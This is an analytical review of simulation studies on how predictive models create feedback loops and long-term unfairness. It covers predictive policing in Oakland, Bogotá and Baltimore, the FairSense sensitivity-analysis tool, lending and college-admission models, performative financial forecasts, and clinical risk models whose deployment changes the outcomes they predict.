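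In one set of simulations, FRA modelled two districts with about 200 crimes a month between them. The simulations start with a year of records, update the forecast every week and send patrols to each district in proportion to its predicted crime. FRA compared a simple rule, which copies each district's share of recorded crime, with naive Bayes, a basic machine-learning method that uses past examples to estimate how likely each category is.

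FRA first simulated two districts with equal crime, but gave one 20% of the patrols and the other 80%. Under the simple rule, the split stayed at 20/80, which is roughly what the urn would give on average. With naive Bayes, the split reached 0/100 after about 40 weeks.

Naive Bayes also produced runaway loops when the districts had equal crime and equal initial patrols. FRA ran this simulation ten times, and all the patrols ended up in district 1 in five runs and in district 2 in the other five. This took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one. Logistic regression, another common method, produced runaway loops too.

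FRA attributes this to the models' tendency to overreact to random variation. When crime is equal in both districts, a loop can run away only if the model predicts a more uneven split than the one in its records. Suppose a model squares the ratio between the two districts' records. If chance produces a 60/40 split, the ratio of 1.5 becomes 2.25, and 69% of patrols go to the first district. If new records match the patrols each time, the next two forecasts for that district are 84% and 96%. The simple rule copies the recorded proportions, so it doesn't enlarge the original fluctuation.

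The simple rule can still produce a runaway feedback loop if crime differs between the districts and residents report little or none of it. One passage of *Bias in algorithms* says that a loop can occur only with machine learning, but FRA's other results and its technical annex contradict this. The annex concludes that machine learning speeds up a loop that the system's design already creates.

### Reporting and visibility

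FRA found that residents' reports make a runaway feedback loop less likely if people in both districts report crime at the same rate. This effect is stronger if people in the district with more crime report at a lower rate, because the extra discoveries there make up for the missing reports. It is weaker if they report at a higher rate.

If two districts have nearly equal crime but one's reporting rate is more than double the other's, most patrols can end up in the district with less crime. The mistake is the one Akpinar and colleagues found in Bogotá, but here patrols also add the crimes they discover to the log.

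Visibility can cause a similar reversal. FRA uses "observability" to mean the chance that police notice a crime while patrolling the district where it happens. Drug dealing on a street corner is easier to notice than fraud. Suppose one district has 100 crimes, of which a patrol would notice 10%, and another has 60, of which it would notice 30%. Equal patrolling would find 10 crimes in the first district and 18 in the second. If nobody reports crime, all the patrols eventually go to the second district, which has less crime. The urn theorem gives the same result if its crime rates stand for the crimes an officer would notice.

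### Patrols concentrated on hotspots

In the two-district simulations, the initial split of patrols mattered less than any other factor FRA examined. The starting records became decisive when FRA changed the patrol rule. FRA simulated 25 districts with a forecasting model like PredPol's and sent each of the five districts with the highest forecasts five times as many patrols as each of the others. The top five therefore get 25 of every 45 patrols, or 56%, so the rule prevents a complete runaway.

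FRA gave all 25 districts the same true crime rate but gave five of them higher historical rates. After a year, predicted crime had risen in those five and fallen in the rest. This pattern held through the second year, apart from random fluctuations. The patrol rule probably explains why the historical rates mattered so much. A district that starts in the top five immediately gets extra patrols, and the crimes those patrols discover help keep it there.

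Even when the historical crime rates matched the true ones, the model came to overestimate crime in the districts with the highest rates within a year. If discoveries of crime rise in proportion to patrols, a district with 25% more crime than its neighbour and five times the patrols would produce 6.25 times as many discoveries. FRA found the same overestimation in a simulation of 138 districts based on car thefts in Berlin in 2019, in the 20 districts with the highest historical rates.

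FRA also tried several remedies. Correcting the historical records seemed to do little by itself, which fits the result with accurate records. Regularisation, which adds a penalty for extreme predictions, had some success, but the penalty has to be strong enough to stop the loop and weak enough to keep the forecasts useful. Higher reporting rates also helped. FRA recommends combining these measures with the filter that Ensign and colleagues proposed.

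The computer assigned every patrol in these simulations. FRA stresses that real police would question a forecast and weigh other information, which could slow a feedback loop, or could make little difference if officers trust the software too much.

### Forecasts compared with ordinary crime maps

A biased forecasting program can still be less biased than the method it replaces. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, by Semsar and colleagues, compares PredPol with the hotspot maps that police analysts have long used. The maps use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump at the site of each past crime and adds the bumps together. One version of the maps uses a month of records and the other uses at least a year. PredPol also uses the longer record but gives more weight to recent crimes.

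Semsar and colleagues tested the three methods in eight settings, which combine 40 or 400 officers, reporting rates of zero or 40%, and either all crimes or only aggravated assaults. They ran each setting 20 times, simulating 300 days from 1 January 2019 in each run. The crimes came from Baltimore's records, and patrols did not affect which crimes occurred. Each day's forecast used the crime history from before the start date plus the crimes that officers had detected or residents had reported since then.

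Each officer has an independent 50% chance of detecting any crime in the same neighbourhood. The probability that at least one of k officers detects it is 1 − 0.5^k, which is 75% for two officers and 99.9% for ten.

On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. Semsar and colleagues measured fairness between neighbourhoods with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when every neighbourhood has the same value. They applied it to patrol numbers and to patrols relative to crime, and PredPol was the most even on both in six settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in patrols relative to crime in six settings, and in average share of patrols in five. (A neighbourhood counts as Black or White according to its largest racial group.)

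Some of these margins were small. When Semsar and colleagues repeated the comparison with reporting rates from zero to 60%, PredPol's Gini coefficient for patrols averaged 11.5% lower than the one-month map's but only 0.3% lower than the long-term map's. Its share of detected crimes was 27.5% higher than the one-month map's and 4.6% higher than the long-term map's. Most of PredPol's advantage over the one-month map, which Semsar and colleagues consider closer to usual police practice, therefore seems to come from using a longer record.

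PredPol's fairness between neighbourhoods worsened in all eight settings during the 300 days, and the maps also became less fair in many of them.

| Measure that worsened over 300 days | PredPol | Long-term map | One-month map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness between neighbourhoods | 8 of 8 settings | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Racial fairness, by patrols relative to crime | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Racial fairness, by average share of patrols | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

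By the last day, the long-term map was detecting the most crime in six settings. Semsar and colleagues therefore warn that PredPol could do worse than the maps over a longer period. Their claim that PredPol amplifies bias fastest is less well supported, because when they varied the reporting rate, PredPol worsened fastest on two of four measures and the one-month map on the other two.

It is also hard to tell how much of the worsening comes from the loop. The log starts with every crime in the city's records, but from the first simulated day it gains only detected and reported crimes, so the quality of the data changes abruptly. The real pattern of crime also changes over the 300 days. Lum and Isaac compared their loop with a run on unaltered records, and a similar comparison for Baltimore would help separate these causes.

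Semsar and colleagues found that detecting more crime went together with fairness between neighbourhoods, while an earlier study by Mohler found a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The detection formula may partly explain the difference. The first officer in a neighbourhood raises the chance of detection by 50 percentage points and the tenth by only 0.1, so spreading officers out is usually the best way to detect more crime.

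The direction of racial bias depended on which crimes were in the log. PredPol's patrols moved towards Black neighbourhoods in most settings when the log covered aggravated assaults, but towards White ones when it covered all crimes. With all crimes included, most of the neighbourhoods it overpoliced most often were White, including Mount Vernon and Canton. Semsar and colleagues note that White neighbourhoods account for a much larger share of crime in the city's worst-affected areas when the data include all crimes. Despite this trend, Black neighbourhoods still received more policing on average in most of the simulations.

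The racial gap narrowed as patrols moved from neighbourhoods of one race, where they had been concentrated, towards those of the other. The gap could have widened again in the opposite direction if the simulation had run longer. These measures also count neighbourhoods rather than people, so they don't capture the many Black visitors whom extra officers may stop in a mostly White city centre.

### Large disparities without a loop

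*Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing* (Barman and Barman, 2026) simulates patrols in Baltimore for 2017 to 2019 and in Chicago for 2022. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces artificial examples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. After training on the locations of recorded crimes, the model produces 60 patrol locations that follow a similar pattern. Each simulated officer has an 85% chance of detecting a crime within 700 feet.

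Barman and Barman's simulation measures the disparity that one round of patrols would produce, but it cannot show whether that disparity grows over further rounds. Each month they train the network on that month's recorded crimes, regardless of what its simulated patrols detected the month before. They describe their results as evidence of a runaway loop, but leave feedback over several rounds to future work.

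The main measure is the detection rate for crimes assigned to Black residents divided by the rate for crimes assigned to White residents. A value of 1 means the two rates are equal.

| City and year | Average monthly ratio | Black rate minus White rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, 2017 | 0.95 | −3.1 percentage points |
| Baltimore, 2018 | 0.08 | −14.2 points |
| Baltimore, 2019 | 15,714 | +1.6 points |
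| Chicago, 2022 | 0.22 | −7.3 points |

The figure of 15,714 is so large because it comes from dividing by detection rates close to zero. The two rates differed that year by only 1.6 percentage points, the smallest difference in the table.

The number of officers had the largest effect in a sensitivity analysis of Baltimore in 2019. The ratio was 7.7 with 30 officers and 0.08 with 60, which reverses the direction of the disparity. It rose to 0.12 with 90 and 0.21 with 120. Barman and Barman attribute the result for 30 officers to the fact that whichever neighbourhood happens to get the patrols dominates the detections.

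Chance may also account for much of the variation between years. Even without overlap, 60 officers with a 700-foot radius cover only about 3.3 square miles, so the location of a few officers can change the result. Barman and Barman used a single random seed. For what appears to be the same case, Baltimore in 2019 with 60 officers, they report a ratio of 15,714 in the main results, about 0.08 in the sensitivity analysis and 0.51 in a test of a possible remedy. They also report 264 monthly observations, but the months, years and modes they list make 88.

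One test replaced 30% of the training records with artificial ones drawn equally from each racial group. The detection rate for Black residents rose from 3.4% to 4.9%, while the rate for White residents fell from 6.7% to 1.6%. The disparity reversed direction but remained 3.3 percentage points. Because the number of officers is fixed, sending more of them to one area leaves fewer for others.

### Whether the data or the model causes the bias

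Akpinar and colleagues blame the data, because a model like PredPol's and a simple moving average of past crime both predicted too few hotspots in low-reporting districts. Chapman and colleagues argued in 2022 that the model is responsible, because its designers assumed that one crime makes others nearby more likely.

According to Semsar and colleagues, Chapman's team ran PredPol on three datasets. One had crime scattered at random, another added two areas with more crime, and the third contained real records. Simulated police went to the ten regions with the highest forecasts, and clearer hotspots formed within 48 days on all three datasets. Without the feedback, no hotspots formed on the random data.

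Semsar and colleagues object that the patrol rule alone could have produced the hotspots. If police can visit only ten regions, discoveries will concentrate there even if the model ranks every region equally. They also point out that the experiment without feedback changed the data but not the model, so it cannot show that the model is at fault. No hotspots formed in that experiment, which suggests that the model's assumptions are not enough to create them from random crime and that feedback from patrols was necessary.

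In an earlier test, Brantingham removed or added between 2% and 20% of the crimes in a dataset to see how much biased recording it takes to change a model. Adding 10% noticeably changed the model's parameters, but removing crimes did so only when the removals were substantial. The biases in Oakland and Bogotá were far larger than 20%, so these results do little to weaken the case against the data.

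The two explanations are compatible. The Bogotá simulation shows that unequal data produce a disparity without a feedback loop, and FRA's simulations show that a model and a patrol rule can exaggerate differences even when the historical records are accurate. In Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues found that changing either the model or the crime data altered the result. Correcting only the data, or only the model and patrol rule, may therefore leave the other source of disparity in place.

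### Why the results conflict

The simulations differ in several assumptions at once, and none of the researchers ran their own data under all of another study's rules. The explanations below are therefore inferences from how the simulations work.

| Simulation | Reporting by residents | Detection by patrols | Deterrence | Where patrols go | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland, Lum and Isaac | Not separate from police records | 20% more crime observed in flagged squares | None | Squares with the highest forecasts | 1 year |
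| Bogotá, Akpinar and colleagues | 13% to 33%, by district | No patrols | None | 50 squares with the highest forecasts, as a recommendation only | 189 days |
| Two districts, FRA | Zero or more, equal or unequal | Five times as likely after a visit; visibility can vary | None | In proportion to the forecast | 20 or 100 years |
| 25 districts, FRA | Standard rate of 20% | Five times as likely after a visit; equal visibility | None | Five times as many to each of the top five | About 2 to 3 years |
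| Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues | Zero or 40%, the same everywhere | 50% for each officer in the neighbourhood | None | Drawn at random according to the forecast | 300 days |
| Baltimore and Chicago, Barman and Barman | 52.1%, in separate runs | 85% for each officer within 700 feet; never added to the log | None | Drawn from the learned pattern of crime | 11 separate months in each year |

Much of the disagreement over how fast a loop grows probably arises because the simulations assume patrols detect different amounts of crime. In the Oakland simulation, patrols could add at most 20% to the crime log, while in the Baltimore simulation a single officer detects half of all crime in a neighbourhood. Real patrols may detect far less. Akpinar and colleagues cite a trial in Pittsburgh in which 20,000 hotspot patrols led to four arrests. An arrest is not the same as a discovered incident, but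 the figure suggests that patrols add little to the log for the serious crimes the trial targeted.

Which kind of bias matters more therefore depends on the crime. Most records of burglary and car theft come from victims, so unequal reporting, as in Bogotá, is likely to matter more than patrol discoveries. Victims seldom report drug offences, so the feedback loop from patrol discoveries, as in the urn model and FRA's simulations without reporting, is more relevant. The choice of crime probably also explains why Lum and Isaac found a bias against Black residents while Semsar and colleagues found patrols moving towards White neighbourhoods.

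A short simulation can miss a runaway. None of FRA's ten runs from an even start reached the extreme in less than 75 weeks (525 days), so a 300-day simulation would have ended too early to show it. The timescales are not directly comparable, because Baltimore has many more crimes for a model to learn from each day. Semsar and colleagues chose 300 days because crime, population and reporting would all change over a longer period. They expect that longer runs could show the racial bias reversing repeatedly.

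The patrol rule also affects how extreme a loop can become. Sending patrols in proportion to the forecast can leave one district with all of them if the model exaggerates differences or crime rates are unequal. FRA's hotspot rule limits the top five districts to a combined 56% of patrols, but their share gets close to that limit immediately because a small lead in the forecast gives a district five times the patrols.

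None of the simulations includes deterrence, although the purpose of hotspot patrols is to reduce crime. In the earlier example of two districts with equal crime, patrols raised district A's log to 40 incidents, compared with 30 in B. If the patrols also deterred a quarter of A's crime, A's log would fall to 30, the same as B's. With more deterrence, A would look safer than B, and patrols would be moved away from A after the next forecast.

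Akpinar and colleagues describe the evidence on deterrence as mixed. The Pittsburgh trial reported that serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hotspots and 24% in long-standing ones, while a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of a reduction. If effects as large as Pittsburgh's are typical, simulations that leave out deterrence could get both the direction and the speed of the loop wrong.

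## Testing a simulation against uncertain parameters

Rerunning any one of the policing simulations would not show whether its assumptions were right. A simulation's results can vary for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

| Source of spread | Policing example | What reduces the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chance between identical runs | Which district ends up with all the patrols in FRA's runs from an even start | More runs |
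| Unknown parameter values | The share of crimes that residents of Baltimore report to the police | Measuring the value in the real world |
| Doubt about the model's structure | None of the models lets patrols deter crime | Building rival models and comparing them with real events |

Running a simulation more times helps only with random variation. The extra runs show how often each outcome occurs under one set of assumptions, but they don't make the outcome of a loop any more predictable.

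### How FairSense works

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that explores the effects of chance and unknown parameters together. The tool is for developers who have not yet built their system and want to know which decisions could make it unfair over time.

The developer supplies a dataset that represents the population, a definition of fairness and two lists of parameters. System parameters are choices the developer makes, such as the type of model or the credit score needed for a loan. Environment parameters describe how the world responds, such as how far a borrower's credit score falls after a default. A configuration is a set of values, one for each parameter.

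At each step of a run, the model makes predictions for a sample of the population and a decision rule acts on them. A distribution-shift function then assigns probabilities to the population's possible next states, based on its current state and the decisions, and the simulation draws one. In the lending case, the simulation draws each change in credit score from one normal distribution for approved applicants and another for refused ones. The next step begins with the changed population, and the developer can retrain the model during the run or leave it unchanged.

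She and her colleagues call the record of one run a trace. Traces of the same configuration differ because the draws differ, so the tool runs each configuration many times (Monte Carlo simulation). It then scores each trace by either the average or the maximum increase in unfairness. The average increase is the mean over the whole trace minus the starting value, and the maximum increase is the peak minus the starting value. If the gap between two groups starts at 2 points and then goes to 4, 9 and 5, the average increase is 3 points and the maximum increase is 7.

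The last stage is the sensitivity analysis. The tool fits a regression that relates a configuration's unfairness score, y, to its parameter values, p:

y = Σ βᵢpᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼpᵢpⱼ + error

The products in the second sum let the effect of one parameter depend on another. An analysis of variance then gives each term an η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in scores that the term accounts for. She and her colleagues treat a term as important if its share is at least 1%.

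Running every configuration can be slow, and in the policing case it took almost five days. A method from software testing reduces the number of runs by choosing a small set of configurations in which every pair of parameter values occurs at least once. This cut the policing case from 105 configurations to 35 without changing the ranking of the significant terms. It cut the lending case from 768 to 33, and the ranking was similar but not identical.

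### Which parameters mattered most

The three cases use lending data from the credit-scoring company FICO, hospital records and a version of the Bogotá crime simulation. The last column of the table compares unfairness at the end of the runs with unfairness at the start.

| Case | Runs | Unfairness measured | Share of variation explained | How far outcomes ranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 6,844 over 768 configurations | Gap in approval rates between Black and White applicants | Lender's objective 76.5%; lender's caution 8.7%; interaction of the two 8.7% | Average rise of 3.2%; more than 5% in about 45% of configurations and at least 10% in about 17% |
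| Opioid scoring | 1,780 over 168 configurations | Gap in average risk score between men and women | Type of model 96.8% | Average gap rose from 0.25% to 2.86%; rise of more than 3.2% in over a quarter of configurations |
| Policing | 2,304 over 105 configurations | Differences between districts in their relative number of predicted hotspots | Discovery rate outside hotspots 68.9%; discovery rate in hotspots 4.6% | Average score rose from 0.74% to 21.5%; rise of more than 25% in about 22% of configurations |

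In the lending case, the lender either maximises profit or gives equal approval rates to the people in each group who would repay. Maximising profit produced less long-term unfairness. An equal-approval policy can lead the lender to approve more people in the lower-scoring group, and the scores of those who default then fall further. The size of that fall by itself accounted for only 1.4% of the variation.

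The opioid case simulates NarxCare, software that gives US doctors and pharmacists a score for a patient's risk of opioid misuse. Patients with high scores may get too little medication and so visit more hospitals, which can raise their scores again. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, widened the gap between men and women much more than a neural network did. She and colleagues varied the score at which doctors respond from 0.3 to 0.7, but it was not among the five most influential terms.

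The policing case adds crimes discovered by patrols to the Bogotá model, which creates a feedback loop. Disparities between districts shrank when police discovered more crime outside the hotspots and grew when they discovered more inside them. The analysis tried only one forecasting model and one number of hotspots, so it cannot show whether the choice of model matters more than the discovery rates. The regression left 26% of the variation unexplained, compared with 3% for lending and 0.5% for opioid scoring.

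### When to stop running

For each configuration, She and colleagues keep adding runs until

1.96 × s / (x̄ × √m) < 0.05

where x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the unfairness score over the m runs so far. The left side is the margin of error of the mean, at 95% confidence, as a fraction of the mean itself. If the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, the rule requires m to exceed (1.96 × 0.3 / (0.05 × 0.5))², or 553. The configuration therefore needs about 550 runs.

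The three case studies needed far fewer runs, averaging about 9, 11 and 22 per configuration. Nine runs are enough only if the standard deviation is below about 8% of the mean, so most of these configurations must have given similar scores from run to run.

Because the margin is relative, the rule requires many more runs when the mean is small. With a mean of 0.05 and the same standard deviation of 0.3, it requires about 55,000 runs, and a score that averages zero never satisfies it. The rule can also end the simulation too early. Suppose the score is district A's final share of patrols, which is 0% or 100% with equal probability. There is a one-in-eight chance that the first three runs all end with every patrol in A. The standard deviation is then zero, so the rule is satisfied unless the developer has set a minimum number of runs.

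### What a precise average can hide

With enough runs, the average in this example is a 50/50 split, which no single run produces. The stopping rule requires about 1,540 runs, after which the developer knows the average to within 2.5 percentage points but still doesn't know what a typical outcome looks like.

The gap between the districts' shares is 100 points in every run, so a few runs are enough to reveal the disparity, but the gap doesn't show that either district can lose. The fairness measures in FairSense are gaps of this kind. A histogram of district A's final share would show both the size of the disparity and its direction.

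A small number of runs also gives only a rough estimate of how often each outcome occurs. If a district gets all the patrols in five runs out of ten, as in FRA's simulation, the 95% confidence interval for the true chance is about 19% to 81%. Even if the true chance were 19%, five or more runs out of ten would end this way about one time in 40. The same result in 50 runs out of 100 would narrow the interval to 40–60%.

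### Lending runs with different winners

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) averages lending simulation runs that went in opposite directions, which affected its results. It simulates a lender serving 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth derived from a public income dataset. The men start out about $13,000 richer on average. Borrowers who repay become wealthier, while a default or refusal leaves wealth unchanged. People apply more often if their group is relatively wealthy or has recently received loans, which creates a reinforcing loop. If the lender approves everyone, the wealth gap grows to about $3.3 million, an unrealistic figure that is useful only for comparing lending rules.

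The lender learns a rule by trial and error, aiming for profit plus some measure of fairness. One version penalises the wealth gap between men and women. Averaging each group's wealth across ten runs and then taking the difference gives a final gap of $72,000. Measuring the size of the gap in each run and then averaging gives $252,000. For example, if men finish $300,000 ahead in one run and women $200,000 ahead in another, the first method gives $50,000 and the second gives $250,000.

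The main comparison of lending rules uses the method that gave $72,000, which understates the gap when different groups finish ahead in different runs. This affects a rule that rewards the lender for approving creditworthy applicants in whichever group it serves worse. The rule's average gap was $208,000, compared with $1.18 million for a lender that considers only profit, but its standard deviation was $1.33 million because the group that finished ahead varied between runs. Measured by the root-mean-square gap, which combines the mean and standard deviation, the rule does slightly worse than the profit-only lender, at about $1.35 million compared with $1.19 million.

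Palit and colleagues also varied two parameters for the lender that penalises the wealth gap:

| Change to the simulation | Average size of the final gap | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $252,000 | $154,000 |
| Feedback half as strong | $96,000 | $30,000 |
| Feedback twice as strong | $1,201,000 | $1,193,000 |
| Starting gap halved | $497,000 | $563,000 |
| Starting gap doubled | $673,000 | $683,000 |

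The final gap appears to grow whether the starting gap is halved or doubled, but this may be chance. Palit and colleagues regard only the improvement under weaker feedback as clearly larger than the variation between runs. More runs would help distinguish real effects from chance, but they would not show which feedback strength is realistic. The tests also used a penalty that adjusts during the simulation, whereas the paper's recommended lending rule has a fixed one.

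The lending models also differ on whether profit-maximising lenders cause less long-term harm than equal-approval lenders. Profit-maximising lenders cause less in FairSense, and a 2020 simulation by D'Amour and colleagues produced a similar result. In *Simulating Eutopia*, the final wealth gap is large with both kinds of lender, at $1.18 million for profit alone and $1.09 million with an equal-approval requirement.

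The disagreement arises partly because She and colleagues rank lenders by approval rates, while Palit and colleagues look mainly at wealth. How they model default probably matters too. In FairSense, a default lowers the borrower's credit score, so generous lending can harm the people it is meant to help. In *Simulating Eutopia*, a default carries no penalty for the borrower, so an extra loan can never leave that borrower poorer. Choosing between these assumptions requires evidence about what happens to real borrowers after they default.

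### Selection between identical groups

A small change in a model's structure can determine whether a disparity fades or lasts. In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026) study admission to a scarce programme, such as a college. Two groups of equal size contain "high" and "low" types, and the college admits high types first. People who attend have a probability p of being high types in the next generation. High types who don't attend have a smaller chance of remaining high, and low types who don't attend stay low.

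If the college has places for a fraction α of the population, the share of high types in both groups tends towards αp. With places for 30% and p = 0.9, that share is 27%. Chance keeps making the two groups' shares differ, especially when the groups are small. With places for 10% of the population and about ten people in each group, nearly all the high types may at some point belong to one group.

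These gaps close again on average, but slowly if college is very effective. Near the resting point, Pokharel and colleagues' equations imply that each generation multiplies the average gap by p(1 − α)/(1 − αp). The gap halves in about five generations when p = 0.9 and α = 0.3, and in nearly ten when p = 0.95 with the same α.

The second version of the model adds an "affinity advantage", a small bonus for whichever group is ahead. People in that group who don't attend college get an extra chance, ε, of being high types, perhaps because successful members help them find work. The groups now stay apart. Solving the equations with ε = 0.03 gives 35% high types in the leading group and 20% in the other. The trailing group ends up with no high types at all if ε reaches

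2α(1 − p)/(1 − 2α)

which is 0.15 in this example. These results describe average behaviour, and in a small population chance could still reverse the lead.

Since the groups start out identical, either can become the leader, and averaging group A's share over many runs would make the outcome look equal. Pokharel and colleagues therefore report the leading group's share. They also ran a more detailed simulation in which ability varies continuously, with 500 people in each group and 100 runs per setting. Without the bonus, the leading group took about half of the places. It took about 60% with a small bonus and often more than 70% with larger ones.

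In their sensitivity tests, the disparity was largest at a moderate level of random variation between generations and smaller at either extreme. A regression like the one in FairSense could miss this kind of effect because it fits a straight line to each parameter, so the rise and fall can cancel out.

### Forecasts that traders act on

More historical data cannot always reveal how strong a feedback loop is. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, proves this for financial forecasting with a simple equation:

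next price change = expected change + β × trading + noise

If nobody traded on the forecast in the past, the trading term was always zero, and the records would be the same for any value of β. But the forecast's accuracy once traders use it depends on β, so even years of extra records from before its use would not help to estimate that accuracy.

The strength of feedback can also change which of two forecasts is better. In Schmitt's example, a signal predicts price changes correctly apart from noise, but trading on it pushes prices the opposite way. One forecast uses the whole signal and the other uses only a quarter of it. Adoption measures how heavily traders act on a forecast. The table gives each forecast's average squared error when its own use affects prices.

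| Adoption | Error using the whole signal | Error using a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.444 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.42 |

The forecast that was better on historical data becomes the worse one once adoption passes about 0.44. Schmitt recommends that developers publish such results as adoption-sensitivity curves, which show performance at every level of adoption instead of only at zero. The crossing point depends on the assumed price effect of trading, and doubling that effect from 1.35 would move the crossing to 0.22. A range of curves would therefore be more informative than a curve for a single value, which could give false confidence.

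Developers can randomise some trades to estimate how trading affects prices. Schmitt derives a limit on the estimate's error that halves when the number of trials quadruples. The result assumes that prices respond in proportion to trading, but studies of real markets find that the response grows roughly with the square root of order size. A linear model would therefore keep some bias however many trials a developer ran. If trades are small enough to have little effect on prices, accuracy on historical data remains a reasonable guide.

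### Whether simulations only return their assumptions

A common objection to this kind of research is that the designers build in the result. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers typically devise a model for one domain, use it to expose unfairness and then propose a policy to reduce it. The remedy is therefore tested under the same assumptions that produced the problem. In *Simulating Eutopia*, for example, wealth differences drive loan applications, so it is unsurprising that penalising those differences works well.

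She and her colleagues did not check their simulations against real outcomes because they know of no suitable data and deploying a system in every configuration would be ethically questionable. Their lending and policing results agreed with earlier theoretical work, but this is weak support because their lending case uses the same dataset and similar lending policies as the earlier analysis.

They reply that a developer can learn which uncertainties matter without an accurate forecast. In the policing case, the discovery rate outside hotspots explained 69% of the variation, while the size of the area that patrols affect around each hotspot explained less than 0.1%. A police force with a limited research budget could reasonably start by measuring the discovery rate.

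This is a good reason to run such simulations, but the ranking also depends on the range assumed for each parameter, because a wider range gives a parameter more opportunity to affect the result. She and colleagues varied the discovery rate outside hotspots from 20% to 50%, and the rate inside them only from 80% to 100%. The rate outside explained 15 times as much variation as the rate inside. Based on their regression coefficients, it would have explained only about seven times as much if both ranges had been equally wide. The order would stay the same, but if two parameters were closer in the ranking, a larger difference in their ranges could reverse it.

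A sensitivity analysis also cannot rank a factor that the model leaves out. Developers can sometimes fix this by turning a doubt about the model's structure into a parameter, as She and colleagues suggest. For example, a policing model could include a deterrence effect that ranges from zero to the size reported in the Pittsburgh trial. The analysis would then show whether measuring deterrence is more urgent than measuring discovery rates.

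## Clinical models that change the outcomes they predict

A hospital that predicts which patients will die hopes to prevent some of those deaths. Preventing them makes the predictions wrong, so a model's accuracy after deployment is hard to interpret.

Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of low-risk and high-risk patients and treats them all. With treatment, 20% of the low-risk patients and 40% of the high-risk patients die. The hospital then introduces a model that correctly tells the two groups apart. If doctors conclude that treating the high-risk group is futile and stop, that group's death rate might rise to 60%. If they give the group extra care instead, the rate might fall to 20%.

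Researchers usually measure discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Doctors' response to the model | Deaths, low-risk | Deaths, high-risk | Deaths per 100 patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20% | 40% | 30 | 0.62 |
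| No treatment for the high-risk group | 20% | 60% | 40 | 0.71 |
| Extra care for the high-risk group | 20% | 20% | 20 | 0.50 |

The model is the same in every row, but it appears to perform best where its use leads to ten extra deaths per 100 patients and appears useless where its use prevents ten deaths per 100.

### When a harmful model still discriminates well

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this can happen. In their setting, a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome from one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour grows fast. The outcome can be good, such as surviving six months, or bad, such as a heart attack. Before deployment, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. The mix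 of patients stays the same.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. They prove that this happens whenever treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both the group with the higher prediction and the group with the lower one. If doctors treated everyone before deployment, the lower-prediction group loses treatment and its outcome rate falls. If they treated no one, the higher-prediction group gains treatment and its rate rises. Either change widens the gap between the groups' rates, which raises the AUC. If treatment makes the outcome less likely in both groups, the gap narrows or reverses and the AUC falls.

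Whether a model is harmful is a separate question from whether it is self-fulfilling. Using a model harms a group of patients if it leads doctors to withdraw a treatment that was helping or add one that hurts. A model that predicts survival can therefore be both harmful and self-fulfilling if doctors used to give everyone a beneficial treatment and now give it only to patients with a good prognosis.

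The proof doesn't depend on how well the model performed on historical data. A hospital could test a model thoroughly at several other hospitals, find it highly accurate and still do harm by using it.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to spare some dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. The centre uses a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth, and reserves the treatment for patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre now treats the patients who benefit least. The survival gap between the groups widens, which makes the model appear to work well.

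The policy in this example resembles real practice. Doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

Because only one group's treatment changes, an analyst who knows the old policy can use the direction of the change in AUC to tell whether the model helped.

| Patients the new policy treats | Patients treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
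|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those with a good prognosis | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those with a poor prognosis | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those with a poor prognosis | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues intend the table for checking models that hospitals have already deployed without a proper evaluation, and don't recommend it for new ones. The table would also fail in many hospitals where doctors treated some patients in each group before they had the model, because treatment could then change in both groups. If low-risk patients gained a useful treatment and high-risk patients lost it, the AUC would rise whether total deaths went up or down.

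Van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated the AUC before and after deployment for a range of plausible treatment effects, keeping only treatments that were beneficial on average. Some harmful models had a higher AUC after deployment, even when neither the treatment effects nor the differences between patients were extreme. For some of these models, the AUC rose by more than 0.1. In the hospital example, withholding treatment raises it by 0.09.

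### What calibration can add

Calibration, by contrast, gets worse whether doctors withhold treatment from high-risk patients or give them extra care. In the hospital example, the model predicted death rates of 20% for the low-risk group and 40% for the high-risk group. When doctors withhold treatment, 60% of the high-risk group die, so the model underestimates their risk. With extra care, 20% die, so it overestimates their risk.

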